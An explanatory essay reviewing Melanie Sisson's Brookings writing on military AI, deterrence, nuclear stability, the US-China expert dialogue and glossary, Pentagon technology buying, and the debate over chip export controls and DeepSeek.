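# Melanie Sisson's work on military AI, autonomy and their governance

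## Who Melanie Sisson is and the ideas her work on military AI relies on

Melanie W. Sisson is a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C., who studies how governments use their armed forces to influence one another without going to war. Since 2020 she has also written about military uses of artificial intelligence. She asks whether AI-enabled forces make war less likely, how the United States should compete with China in AI, and how the two countries could keep a malfunction or a reckless order from turning into a crisis. Her work on AI consists of a handful of essays and briefs plus one analytical model, and most of it is argument rather than empirical testing. Her one large empirical study is about military coercion, not AI, but it is the best place to start because its findings make her doubts about military technology much easier to follow.

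She came to AI through defense analysis. According to the CV Brookings publishes, she spent two years at the FBI and then worked from 2005 to 2014 at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that has long worked for the U.S. military. There she wrote about terrorism and American bases overseas. After a few years at a mental health center in Denver, she ran the defense strategy program at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, from 2018 to 2020. She was then vice president of analysis at Govini, a young company that makes AI for national security, before joining Brookings in 2021. She also consults for the Defense Department, so she is a skeptic who has worked for a vendor of military AI and advises its main customer. Brookings' profile gives her current focus as U.S. nuclear strategy and the role of nuclear weapons in foreign policy, so AI is probably not the main subject of her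 work.

### Some vocabulary

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that acting would do it more harm than good. In May 2019, for example, the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to the Middle East ahead of schedule to deter Iran from aggression in the Persian Gulf. Military coercion is a wider term for using or threatening limited force to change another state's behavior without fighting a full war. The United States used coercion in 2018 when it bombed Syrian research and military sites to convince Bashar al-Assad to stop using chemical weapons. Both examples come from the Stimson Center's summary of *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020). Sisson treats deterrence as one of two forms of coercion. The other is compellence, which means getting a state to start or stop doing something.

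Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea keeps it even if an enemy destroys every base on land. When two rivals both have it, each can expect devastating retaliation for a first strike, and that expectation deters them from launching one.

NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. It includes satellites that detect missile launches and the radio links that carry launch orders to submarines. It is hard to say exactly where NC3 ends. The U.S. Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks feed into them.

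ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) covers finding, watching and tracking forces and targets. A drone that photographs a port is doing ISR, and AI can help by searching thousands of pictures for warships.

### What the coercion study found

Sisson doubts that superior weapons produce the behavior their owner wants, and she bases this doubt largely on Sisson, Siebens and Blechman's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020). The book is a successor to Blechman and Kaplan's *Force without War* (1978), which analyzed 215 American shows of force since the Second World War. The newer study covers January 1991 to June 2018, when the United States had by far the strongest military in the world. If superior arms reliably produced compliance, the effect should appear in those years. Across more than 100 incidents, American coercion failed as often as it succeeded.

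In *How the United States Can Use Force Short of War*, a 2020 Brookings webinar on the book, Sisson explained what counted as an incident. Someone had to have already challenged a U.S. interest, and the United States had to have responded with its armed forces, against an identified actor and for a stated purpose. The researchers took that purpose from American leaders at face value, then recorded whether the target complied with a specific demand, such as to stop harming civilians or to leave a border alone. They did not assess whether the larger policy worked, so they did not code whether Haiti became a democracy. The data contain eight kinds of demand and 14 target countries, and exclude the War on Terror.

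An operation counts as "short of war" if the target still had a choice, even if U.S. forces used live fire, as they did in 21 of the cases. The four-day bombing of Iraq in 1998 counts because Saddam Hussein could decide whether to comply with UN resolutions. Operation Desert Storm in 1991 does not, because the United States was going to drive his army from Kuwait whatever he decided.

Surprisingly, the number of U.S. forces already in a region had no detectable effect on whether the target gave in. Bombing had no detectable effect either. Moving forces in from outside the region did help, whatever the mix of forces. Barry Blechman, one of the co-editors, added that an amphibious group worked as well as an aircraft carrier. Specific demands raised the odds of success, while vague public threats lowered them. Sanctions also lowered them, which Sisson said she had not expected. Success also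 depended heavily on the aim. Michael O'Hanlon, the webinar's moderator, cited success rates from the book of 92 percent for protecting allies' territory and 17 percent for changing a regime.

Sisson's explanation is that coercion is a form of communication. A leader who has already decided to act despite a garrison that has been in the region for decades learns nothing new from its presence, whereas the arrival of a unit from overseas is new information. The target, not the United States, decides what counts as painful. Blechman's example was the Bosnian war, in which Slobodan Milošević dismissed the first American airstrikes, on air-defense batteries and other military targets, as unserious. The bombing began to work only when it hit things he cared about. Sisson applies this reasoning to AI in her 2021 papers on deterrence.

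Sisson called the study's statistical analysis, which two University of Maryland scholars ran, causal rather than merely correlational. That seems too strong, because American leaders chose when to send forces and when to bomb, and they presumably chose differently in easy cases and hard ones. Sisson made this point about bombing herself. By the time bombs are falling, both sides may be so determined that nothing short of war will move either, and bombing then looks useless because it is used in the worst cases. The same worry applies to sanctions and to the deployments that seemed to help.

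The type of force also mattered. According to the Stimson Center's summary, air and naval forces helped against weak targets while ground troops were counterproductive, and the reverse was true against strong targets.

The study has another limit, which matters more for the argument about AI. Every case in the data began after general deterrence, the broad discouragement that stops challenges from arising, had already failed. If a large garrison prevented a crisis, that crisis isn't in the data. The study is good evidence that military superiority does not settle a dispute once a challenger has decided to act, but it can't show whether superiority deters challenges, which is what most advocates of a stronger military, with or without AI, say it is for.

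### First work on military AI

Sisson's first publication on AI is a three-page summary of the discussion at a two-day workshop held at UN headquarters in August 2019. It appeared in *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 volume that grew out of the workshop. The Stimson Center, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs organized the event. The views in the summary are the participants' and not necessarily hers. They worried less about killer robots than about AI that helps commanders decide. Such systems can be hard to understand, people may trust them instead of checking them, and fear of being slower than the enemy pushes leaders to act on whatever the machine presents. Connecting several AI systems could also hide a malfunction in command and control. The participants feared that arms racing would bring wasteful spending, growing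 mutual suspicion and the early fielding of badly tested systems. They also saw benefits, including better intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance and fewer civilian casualties. The discussion of governance stalled because experts could not agree on what words like "autonomy" meant. The participants' practical recommendations included a set of common terms.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

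American and Chinese experts were about to take up that job. A Track II dialogue is a series of regular unofficial talks between experts of different countries, held outside government negotiations. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began one on AI and national security in October 2019. By June 2026 it had held 14 rounds, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

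Several participants described the history of the talks at a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks on the American side, recalled that people in both capitals spoke loudly of an AI arms race but had very little contact with each other. Early on, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI could fail. If Americans believe that the Chinese do not understand the dangers and will deploy AI carelessly, they have a reason to cut corners too, and vice versa. Meserole thought the memos removed that excuse. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote crisis scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, so that the players could discuss the danger without defending their own country.

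These accounts come from the project's organizers and should be read with that in mind. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, conceded that political tension had limited what the talks achieved. The best sign of the talks' influence concerns nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* records that by April 2024 both teams agreed that humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use them. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle that November. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the talks led to the presidents' agreement.

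Defining terms became a separate project within the dialogue. According to Tsinghua CISS's interim report (2024), the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and they had reached a joint interpretation of 25. The two sides then published parallel glossaries instead of one compromise text, so that each could see what the other meant. The American glossary appeared in August 2024, with additions in March 2025 and January 2026.

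The U.S. glossary (Brookings, 2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts follow their government in dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and they would prohibit only the unacceptable ones. To be unacceptable, a weapon must be lethal, run its whole mission without human control, have no means of being stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human prediction. A drone that circles a battlefield, picks its own target and strikes, but has an abort button, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Under the Chinese definition it would not be banned, because someone can stop it. Both governments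 could therefore endorse a ban on "unacceptable autonomous weapons" while understanding it to cover different weapons.

The Chinese and American entries define "meaningful human control" differently. The Chinese experts say it is not an official military term and take it to mean human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike. The American definition requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, proper testing of the weapon and proper training of its operators. An officer who approves every strike on a screen while knowing almost nothing about the targets could meet the Chinese definition but would not meet the American one. Neither entry binds a government, and the American definition comes from a think tank primer.

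The public record doesn't show whether Sisson wrote any of the glossary. Her *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) shows that she belongs to the U.S. delegation, but Brookings credits the glossary only to the American experts as a group. One entry defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis," a phrase close to the central term of her own 2025 crisis model, though this shared vocabulary doesn't establish who wrote the entry.

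### Main writings on AI

- 2020: workshop summary in *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*. Jennifer Spindel, Paul Scharre, Vadim Kozyulin and Wu Jinhuai wrote the volume's other papers.
- September 2021: *War is Interested in You*, on high-tech deterrence.
- November 2021: *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence*.
- September 2022: *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China*. Co-authored, although her CV gives only her own name.
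- November 2022: *Artificial Intelligence, Geopolitics, and the U.S.-China Relationship*.
- 2025: *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The crisis model is Sisson's; Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian wrote responses to it.

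## Whether AI-enabled forces prevent war

By 2021 many people in the American defense community thought the best way to prevent a war with China or Russia was to have far more advanced conventional forces than either. Sisson wrote two papers that year arguing against relying on this idea. A former deputy secretary of defense and a former Silicon Valley executive stated it most plainly in The Atlantic's *How to Stop the Next World War* (2022). They expected new technologies and sharper rivalries to make a great-power war significantly more likely within the decade, and wrote that the best way to deter one was for the U.S. military to restore its technological superiority.

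*Kill ’Em All?*, published in War on the Rocks, quotes Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense for policy. She imagined an American force that could destroy every Chinese ship in the South China Sea, from submarines to merchant vessels, in three days. If China's leaders believed the threat, they might hesitate to blockade or invade Taiwan, because they would have to consider whether the invasion might fail and whether Taiwan was worth losing the whole fleet. Finding and hitting that many ships in three days would presumably require AI, because human analysts could not sort the data fast enough.

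### Sisson's reply

In Brookings' *War is interested in you* (September 2021), Sisson accepts that the military will and should adopt machine learning, autonomy and other new technologies, but denies that adopting them ensures deterrence. She also distinguishes deterring China and Russia from guarding against war. A government can convince its rival that a deliberate attack would not be worthwhile and still end up in a war that neither side wanted, because one of them misread the other's deployments or miscalculated its response. She thinks this danger grows when technology changes quickly, because nobody is sure what the new tools can do.

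Sisson also worries that better weapons, which she calls a "fancier hammer," might tempt the leaders who own them to see more nails, or to use the hammer where the job needs a scalpel. She takes the 20-year war in Afghanistan as evidence that American leaders already misjudged what force can achieve, and she thinks better weapons could worsen that judgment. Her coercion study indirectly supports her view, since it also found that superior forces did not reliably produce compliance.

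The essay is short and contains no case in which a high-tech deterrent caused a war. Afghanistan shows overconfidence in force, but it was not a failed attempt to deter a great power with advanced weapons. Sisson's point that superiority guarantees nothing also does little to answer opponents who say it is the *best* deterrent. She would need to show that some other policy deters better, and she doesn't try to.

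Sisson argues that planners should start from worst cases and examine a strategy for the ways it might cause a war, instead of assuming that they know what deters one. She doesn't work through an example, but her test could be applied to Flournoy's force. In a crisis, Chinese commanders would know that their ships could be sunk within three days, which gives them a reason to scatter the fleet or fire first. American sensors would detect the ships moving, and American commanders, who also fear losing the opening hours of a war, might mistake the movement for the start of an invasion and attack.

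The United States would have to fix this problem before relying on the force, though it doesn't prove that the force is a bad idea. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a deterrent threat has to come with reassurance, because an adversary that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. AI can make a threat more credible by making it faster, but the same speed undermines reassurance if nobody could halt the attack once it began. She concludes that military AI will not have a uniform effect on deterrence. This seems right, and it counts against Sisson's opponents more than against Sisson.

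The best evidence so far on what AI adds to American firepower comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, U.S. forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources and recommended targets. AI also cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported that by the second week Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. The tools were plainly useful in battle, though they did not prevent a mistaken strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed 156 civilians on the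 first day. Evidence that they deter is much harder to find. Destroying launchers reduces what Iran can fire but not its willingness to fire what is left, and in late November ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) still described exchanges of strikes, stalled talks and Iranian claims of attacks on shipping. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory." His view is very close to Sisson's hammer. But because the United States started this war, it is weak evidence of whether AI-enabled forces would stop China from starting one, and nobody has separated the effect of the AI from that of the aircraft and bombs.

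### A proposal to measure deterrence

Sisson later suggested a way to replace guesses about deterrence with data. She and Dan Patt, a defense technology specialist, described it in *A deterrence response monitoring capability for the US Department of Defense*, which Brookings published in June 2023. They reason that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid war, so a war between them would almost certainly come from miscommunication, misperception, miscalculation or accident. They conclude that the most valuable use of new technology is to learn how Chinese forces react to American actions.

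Sisson and Patt's worked example is China's maritime militia, a government-subsidized fleet of supposedly commercial boats that often harass other countries' ships. The system would first establish how these boats normally behave. It would combine the identification signals that ships broadcast, their other radio emissions, and satellite images from cameras and from radar, which works at night and in bad weather. Software would turn this data into a travel history for each vessel and flag departures from routine. The Pentagon would then take a deliberate action and watch for changes in the boats' behavior. For example, the U.S. Coast Guard might hold an exercise with the Philippine Coast Guard, or a major newspaper might report on illegal fishing in a particular area. Over many such trials, the Pentagon would learn which actions China finds threatening and which it ignores. They estimate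 that a first experiment would cost $50 million to $90 million a year.

Sisson and Patt compare the method to the way Facebook estimates whether an advertisement caused a purchase. The comparison is useful, but it also shows the plan's main weakness. By their count, Facebook served more than 10 trillion ads to around 2 billion people in 2020. The Pentagon could run perhaps a few dozen exercises a year, on one government, which would probably work out that it was the subject of an experiment and could stage its reactions. The smaller, more structured audience is mostly a disadvantage for statistical purposes, although Sisson and Patt treat it as an advantage.

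The scheme could test part of Sisson's claim about high-tech forces. If the Navy sent uncrewed ships to one area and ordinary patrols to a similar one, a sharper Chinese reaction to the uncrewed ships would be evidence that new technology provokes or confuses. The scheme can't show whether those ships deter an invasion of Taiwan, because a quiet militia might mean that China is deterred, indifferent or waiting. A deliberate probe might also start the kind of incident it was meant to help avoid, so the proposal itself needs to pass Sisson's test.

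The premise about motives matters even more. Flournoy's threat is meant to deter a Chinese government that has weighed the costs and is inclined to invade, while Sisson and Patt are concerned with two governments blundering into war. Both are possible, but military strength matters most for preventing a deliberate invasion and clear signals matter most for preventing a blunder. Sisson and Patt say only that it is "reasonable to assume" that China shares the American wish to avoid war.

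### How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

Flournoy's threat includes submarines and, taken literally, any that carry nuclear missiles. A force built to deter an invasion could therefore also endanger the weapons China counts on for retaliation. Sisson (2021) discusses this overlap between conventional and nuclear uses in *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence*. She wrote the paper that November for the Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon program that invites analysis from outside experts.

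Sisson argues that nuclear deterrence works only while each side believes in the other's second-strike capability. States have sustained that belief by defending some weapons, such as those in hardened silos, and hiding others on mobile launchers or under the sea. AI could make hidden weapons easier to find by improving surveillance, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command and control (NC3) could undermine a state's ability to respond.

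The surveillance argument is that sensors, AI and uncrewed vehicles together let a state find, follow and target nuclear weapons that used to be safe because nobody knew where they were. Sensors are getting cheaper, more precise and more common, and AI can quickly search the mass of data they produce. Uncrewed vehicles with compact, long-lasting power sources can carry the sensors underwater, through the air and into space, and stay there. A state could gain this ability without intending to. A network of underwater drones that watches for ordinary warships might also detect a missile submarine.

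A country with few nuclear weapons then has reason to fear that a first strike could find most of them. Sisson expects it to build more, spread them over more places and move more of them to sea, where they will be able to hide the longest. China was already expanding and dispersing its arsenal and investing in submarines when she wrote. She thought the United States and Russia did not yet need more missile submarines but would come under growing pressure to build them. The incentive she describes is plausible, but China's build-up isn't strong evidence for it. She says many of the new technologies were still more planned than built, so the build-up presumably had other causes too.

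Surveillance might also change how a country that fears losing its weapons operates them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that the less confident states are in their second strike, the more likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. A government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes might automate its early warning, or let local commanders launch without further orders. Sisson's paper discusses only the build-up. If Horowitz is right, a worse result than the build-up is that governments would have less chance to correct a false alarm.

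The cyber argument is shorter and, in Sisson's view, more urgent. NC3 systems are not immune to intrusion, and the tools for breaking in will improve as AI does. An intruder might cause an accident or an unintended launch, disable a country's ability to launch, or redirect its missiles. Even if an attack didn't work, a government that believed it had disabled its enemy's NC3 would no longer expect retaliation, and deterrence would fail. Cyber tools are also cheap, which makes them attractive to countries such as Iran and North Korea that can't compete in expensive weapons. Sisson concedes that open sources don't show whether anyone has targeted an NC3 system or how good the defenses are.

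She is much less worried about hypersonic missiles, which fly lower than ballistic missiles and can maneuver at very high speed. Analysts disagreed about whether they evade detection and missile defense. Even if they do, she argues, they mainly threaten targets that have been vulnerable for decades, especially missiles in fixed silos. They still can't hit a submarine whose location is unknown. By the same reasoning, the United States doesn't need its own hypersonic missiles to remain able to retaliate.

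Sisson wrote about narrow tools, including machine learning, and excluded general AI, which she defined as "fully intellectually realized, sentient AI." That was a reasonable limit in 2021, but the line between narrow and general AI has since become hard to draw. The Washington Institute describes Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose language model, as an extra reasoning layer within Maven during the Iran war. Such a model is far less narrow than an image classifier, whether or not it meets her definition. The exclusion also leaves out a route to war that doesn't depend on AI making submarines visible. Lonergan cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that a country might launch a preventive strike because its rival was close to building superintelligent AI.

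### Whether nuclear forces can keep hiding

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, disputes the idea that better data will make nuclear forces impossible to hide. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) sets out the argument of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). American commanders have made such promises before. In 1996 the Air Force chief of staff predicted that it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. Geist thinks such promises keep failing for reasons that faster computers won't remove.

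One reason is that the data may be wrong. Sensors break and enemies plant false information. An analyst needs a theory of which data are bad in order to discount them, and more data of the same doubtful quality can't supply one. The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many arrangements of missiles and decoys could produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule out some arrangements, but the computer must check each new reading against all the others, and the work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power. The answer may then arrive after the launchers have moved, when it is useless.

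As Lin explains, the complexity argument holds only for the worst cases. Real battlefields may be easier. For example, the problem is easy if a country always parks its launchers near the same few roads. An approximate answer also often takes far less computing than a perfect one.

Geist's better argument is that a country that fears for its missile launchers can respond by using decoys and interfering with enemy sensors. It can test these tricks on its own forces, while the attacker has to plan without knowing them, and AI could help design them. When radar exposed bombers, air forces responded by jamming it and flying low. Current experience with AI also supports Geist's argument. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell 2026), an Army intelligence adviser says that automated target recognition has proved useful but that automated intelligence analysis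 "doesn't exist today." Telling a real launcher from a decoy requires that kind of analysis and is harder than recognizing a launcher in a photograph.

Horowitz adds practical obstacles. To destroy a mobile missile force, an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. At sea, underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and watching even a few chokepoints would take very many sensors. He also says there is no empirical evidence yet to settle the dispute.

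Sisson counts a state's second strike as sufficient if it can land any nuclear weapon on the attacker's territory, which makes her own argument harder to sustain. An attacker that finds 95 percent of the missiles would still fail by this definition, and one that relies on AI would need it to be almost perfect against an enemy trying hard to fool it. Geist and Horowitz seem to have the better case on how vulnerable these forces actually are, at least for large arsenals and submarines.

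But Sisson's argument is as much about what governments believe as about whether their forces can actually be found. A government may wrongly fear that its forces are exposed, or its rival may wrongly believe that software has found them all. Horowitz expects this sort of overconfidence when a technology is new. Decoys can protect a missile force, but they also make it harder to tell whether the force is preparing to attack, which brings back the misperception that worried Sisson in her first essay. A government can also protect its ability to retaliate by building more missiles, so Geist could be right that second strike survives while Sisson is right that preserving it leads to an arms race.

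### Whether states would limit their own surveillance

Sisson wants the United States to modernize its nuclear-armed aircraft and submarines and to build NC3 defenses with enough backups to keep working after a successful intrusion. She says silo-based missiles may have other uses but do not counter the new technologies. The United States can make these improvements alone, but it will also need international agreements, some to restrict ISR and others to ban physical and cyber attacks on NC3, including its satellites.

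The limits on ISR are the least convincing part of the plan. Surveillance is valuable every day for finding ordinary warships and warning of an attack, and the United States and China were both investing heavily in it. Sisson recommends in the same paper that the United States keep investing in its own ISR. Two years later, in their monitoring proposal, she and Patt praised technology that can persistently watch Chinese activity in every domain, including under the sea. The monitoring is meant to avoid misunderstandings, but Sisson warned in her 2021 paper that surveillance can expose nuclear forces as a byproduct of another mission, so Chinese commanders would have little reason to find that purpose reassuring.

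She leaves room for a modest version, since she writes of controls on the *manner of use* of ISR and on the targeting of weapons. Two governments might agree, for instance, not to trail each other's missile submarines with drones. Each could sometimes catch the other breaking that rule, whereas neither could tell what software the other runs on its satellite images, many of which are sold commercially. A state might accept the drone rule if it feared for its own submarines more than it valued finding its rival's. The rule probably appeals more to China than to the United States, whose larger fleet is harder to eliminate.

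A ban on attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has better prospects. Every nuclear state loses if a rival's launch system malfunctions, and none has to give up its ordinary surveillance to sign. Colin Kahl later proposed a pledge on NC3 too. Verification would still be difficult. A defender can't easily tell whether a hacker has broken in to spy or to prepare an attack, and NC3 shares networks with the conventional forces that an enemy would want to attack in a war.

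## How the United States should compete with China in AI

Sisson doubts that better weapons keep the peace, but she wants the United States to be strong in AI. She would put most of the effort into American talent, research and purchasing, and much less into keeping technology away from China. Opponents of this approach answer that advanced chips are the one ingredient of AI that Washington can withhold.

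### The 2022 brief

Sisson set out the fullest version of her program with four Brookings colleagues. *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China* (Brandt, Kreps and colleagues, 2022) makes recommendations on talent, norms and standards, research, and trade and investment. Because the brief has five authors, outsiders can't tell which recommendations are Sisson's.

On talent, their main complaint is that federal data are too coarse to show whether the country is strong or weak in a given technical field. They want several departments to collect better data and match them to industry forecasts. They also want more vocational training, because new industries need welders and machine operators as well as engineers. Finally, they call for a study of whether the country issues enough H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers.

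They want the State Department to have staff who can take part in the international bodies that write technical standards for AI. China's government directs the country's work in these bodies, while private companies lead the American work. This part of the paper covers military AI briefly. They think the United States should work with other countries to make sure that AI-enabled weapons are properly tested. They also want it to hold more frequent expert talks with China about high-risk uses, since Americans also benefit if China handles those risks well.

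The research recommendations have held up less well. Brandt and colleagues thought conventional processors were approaching their limits and recommended funding optical chips, brain-inspired chips and quantum machine learning. Since then, most progress has come from using growing numbers of conventional AI chips. Chan (2026), a Brookings China specialist, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that American data centers now use hundreds of thousands of these chips at a time. Access to them is therefore more valuable than the brief assumed.

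Brandt and colleagues say the United States has mostly played defense on trade. They accept export controls "tailored to advanced military technologies," but warn that broad ones cost American companies sales and invite retaliation. They would rather keep a three-month reserve of chips and spread production across more countries, since Taiwan made 92 percent of the most sophisticated chips. They don't explain how to tailor a control on AI, when the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks out warships.

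### Why the Pentagon struggles to buy technology

Brandt and colleagues also want the Defense Department to stop developing most technology itself and concentrate on buying and using it. Industry pays for about 70 percent of American research and development and the federal government for about 20 percent, and they think companies are better at turning the money into working products. Their proposal requires the department to be a good customer, and Sisson had argued seven months earlier that it was not.

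Sisson's *Why can't the Pentagon buy the cutting-edge technology it needs?* (Brookings, February 2022) begins with what Silicon Valley calls the "valley of death," where the Pentagon pays a company to develop a promising tool, then fails to find the money to buy it in quantity. Contracting and budgeting rules also make buying harder. Congress had just ordered reforms of both, which Sisson thought were sensible but insufficient, because the main problem was that the department didn't know what to buy.

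She attributes this to the success of American precision weapons against Iraq in 1991 and in Kosovo in 1999, which gave planners little reason to rethink how they fought. They kept treating technology as a set of parts for large platforms that strike from a distance, such as the F-35 fighter and the Ford-class aircraft carrier. Sisson argues that those victories owed a lot to weak enemies, easy terrain and older equipment, and that a war with China would offer none of these advantages. She thinks mobile, expendable tools that help small units make their own decisions would be a better investment.

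Her model is the Marine Corps, which worked out what its dispersed units had to do and then bought a proven drone, the MQ-9 Reaper, instead of waiting for money for a more ambitious one. She took the same approach a year later before the House Armed Services Committee, in *The pressing threat of the Chinese Communist Party to US national defense* (Sisson, 2023). She starts from a specific task, surviving a Chinese first strike, and asks for the technology it requires: uncrewed systems that can launch sensors and anti-ship missiles without a runway, and command networks that keep working under electronic and cyber attack.

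This is good advice for buying a drone, but it fits general-purpose AI less well, because people often discover what a language model is useful for only after they have it. A department that waits for a clear requirement might therefore wait too long.

### The chip controls and the 2025 essay

On October 7, 2022, a week after the brief came out, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. These controls went well beyond military technology. At the brief's launch, recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Sisson had already said there was "a real limit" to how far policy could constrain technologies that were spreading anyway. She also said she saw no security reason strong enough to justify separating the two economies.

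That November, Sisson developed the objection in a paper for a German foundation, *Artificial Intelligence, Geopolitics, and the US-China Relationship*. She argued that nobody knows which uses of AI will matter in war, so the United States can slow China's military AI only by slowing Chinese innovation in general. Officials described the controls as a high fence around a small yard, but Sisson thought the effects would be more like those of damming a river. She expected any slowdown to be "transient," because earlier American sanctions had already led Chinese firms to invest in doing without American suppliers.

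She also thought the controls gave up a way to deter an attack on Taiwan, because the United States can't threaten to cut off China's access to the best chips once it has already done so. In her House testimony three months later, she still listed lost access to "critical inputs" among the consequences China would face for an attack, so she presumably thought there were other things left to withhold.

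In her 2025 essay "The limits of hindering China's high-technology sector," part of Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Sisson writes that relations were already slowly deteriorating when the controls made them sharply worse. More controls would do less further damage but would also achieve less, because China has adjusted. As evidence she cites R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed under American restrictions and released in early 2025. She suggests that policymakers concentrate on strengthening America instead of weakening China, which might also allow talks about military AI.

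The essay mostly extends the 2022 brief. Both recommend investment at home and talks with China, and the controls imposed in October 2022 were broader than those the brief endorsed. Sisson did become less confident that controls are worth having. In 2022 she and her co-authors called limited controls sensible, but in 2025 she called attempts to slow China's industry "possibly fruitless" and proposed replacing them. She doesn't say whether the narrow military controls should stay.

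Her argument has a gap. If China has already taken the controls into account, keeping them does little new harm, and dropping them may not win much goodwill. The talks she wants have also continued despite the controls. The two presidents' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons came two years after the controls began, which shows that they didn't make agreement impossible, though they may still have done diplomatic harm. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent a conflict.

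The domestic half of her plan has also had problems. The 2022 brief relied on the National Science Foundation's budget growing from $9 billion to more than $19 billion by 2027. In the same 2025 collection as Sisson's essay, Nicol Turner Lee writes that budget cuts had shrunk the foundation's computer science funding by 31 percent. Relying on American strength is riskier if the government is cutting the research behind it.

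### The case for controls

Sullivan (2022) gave the main argument for the controls three weeks before they appeared, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for advanced chips, where the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Chips deserve special treatment because much else depends on them, including AI and the modernization of armed forces. He also pointed to Russia, where Western restrictions had forced the use of chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

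Sisson's point about unpredictable uses can support this policy as easily as undermine it. If nobody can tell which AI systems will matter in war, a government can't list the dangerous ones and ban them, but it can restrict the hardware that nearly all of them need. At the Brookings event, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council explained how the administration chose which products to control. A control makes no sense, he said, if China can quickly copy the product or another country will sell it instead. Chipmaking machines are extraordinarily hard to build, so China can't quickly copy them, and American officials were negotiating with allies to keep them from selling China the machines.

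On this view, a temporary slowdown would not be a failure either. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo setting a five- or six-year horizon for the policy's goals. If AI advances quickly, a lead of even a few years could let a country build military systems that a rival can't match for a long time afterwards. The "transient" effect Sisson describes would then be what the policy was meant to achieve.

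Thomas Wright, a Brookings colleague who has worked on competition with China inside government, made a broader criticism of *The United States, China, and the Competition for Control* (Sisson 2024), a book about whether the two countries want incompatible world orders. He reads her as arguing that the United States can deter China without restricting its access to high-end technology products, as long as it keeps investing in its own forces and doesn't undermine its alliances. In Brookings' *Does the United States need a China rethink?*, he calls this "overly complacent" because the AI race could upset the balance of power and American AI depends on chips from Taiwan. He also found it hard to tell what she would do differently about controls. That criticism seems fair, going by his description of the book, but the 2025 essay is clearer.

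### What DeepSeek's success shows

Sisson treats R1 as a warning that obstruction has limits, so it matters which chips DeepSeek had. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which it trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to its technical report on V3 (2024). Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 export rules, mainly by slowing the connections between chips, and could legally sell it there until Washington restricted it in October 2023. DeepSeek could therefore have bought the chips legally, but its report gives no purchase dates to confirm this.

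R1 is therefore weaker evidence than Sisson suggests. DeepSeek succeeded with good American chips that the first version of the rules allowed, so its success is little evidence of what it could have done under rules that kept them out. Sisson is right, though, that necessity leads to invention. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slow connections, and Chan says efficiency is a much more central aim for Chinese labs than for American ones because the Chinese labs have so little computing power.

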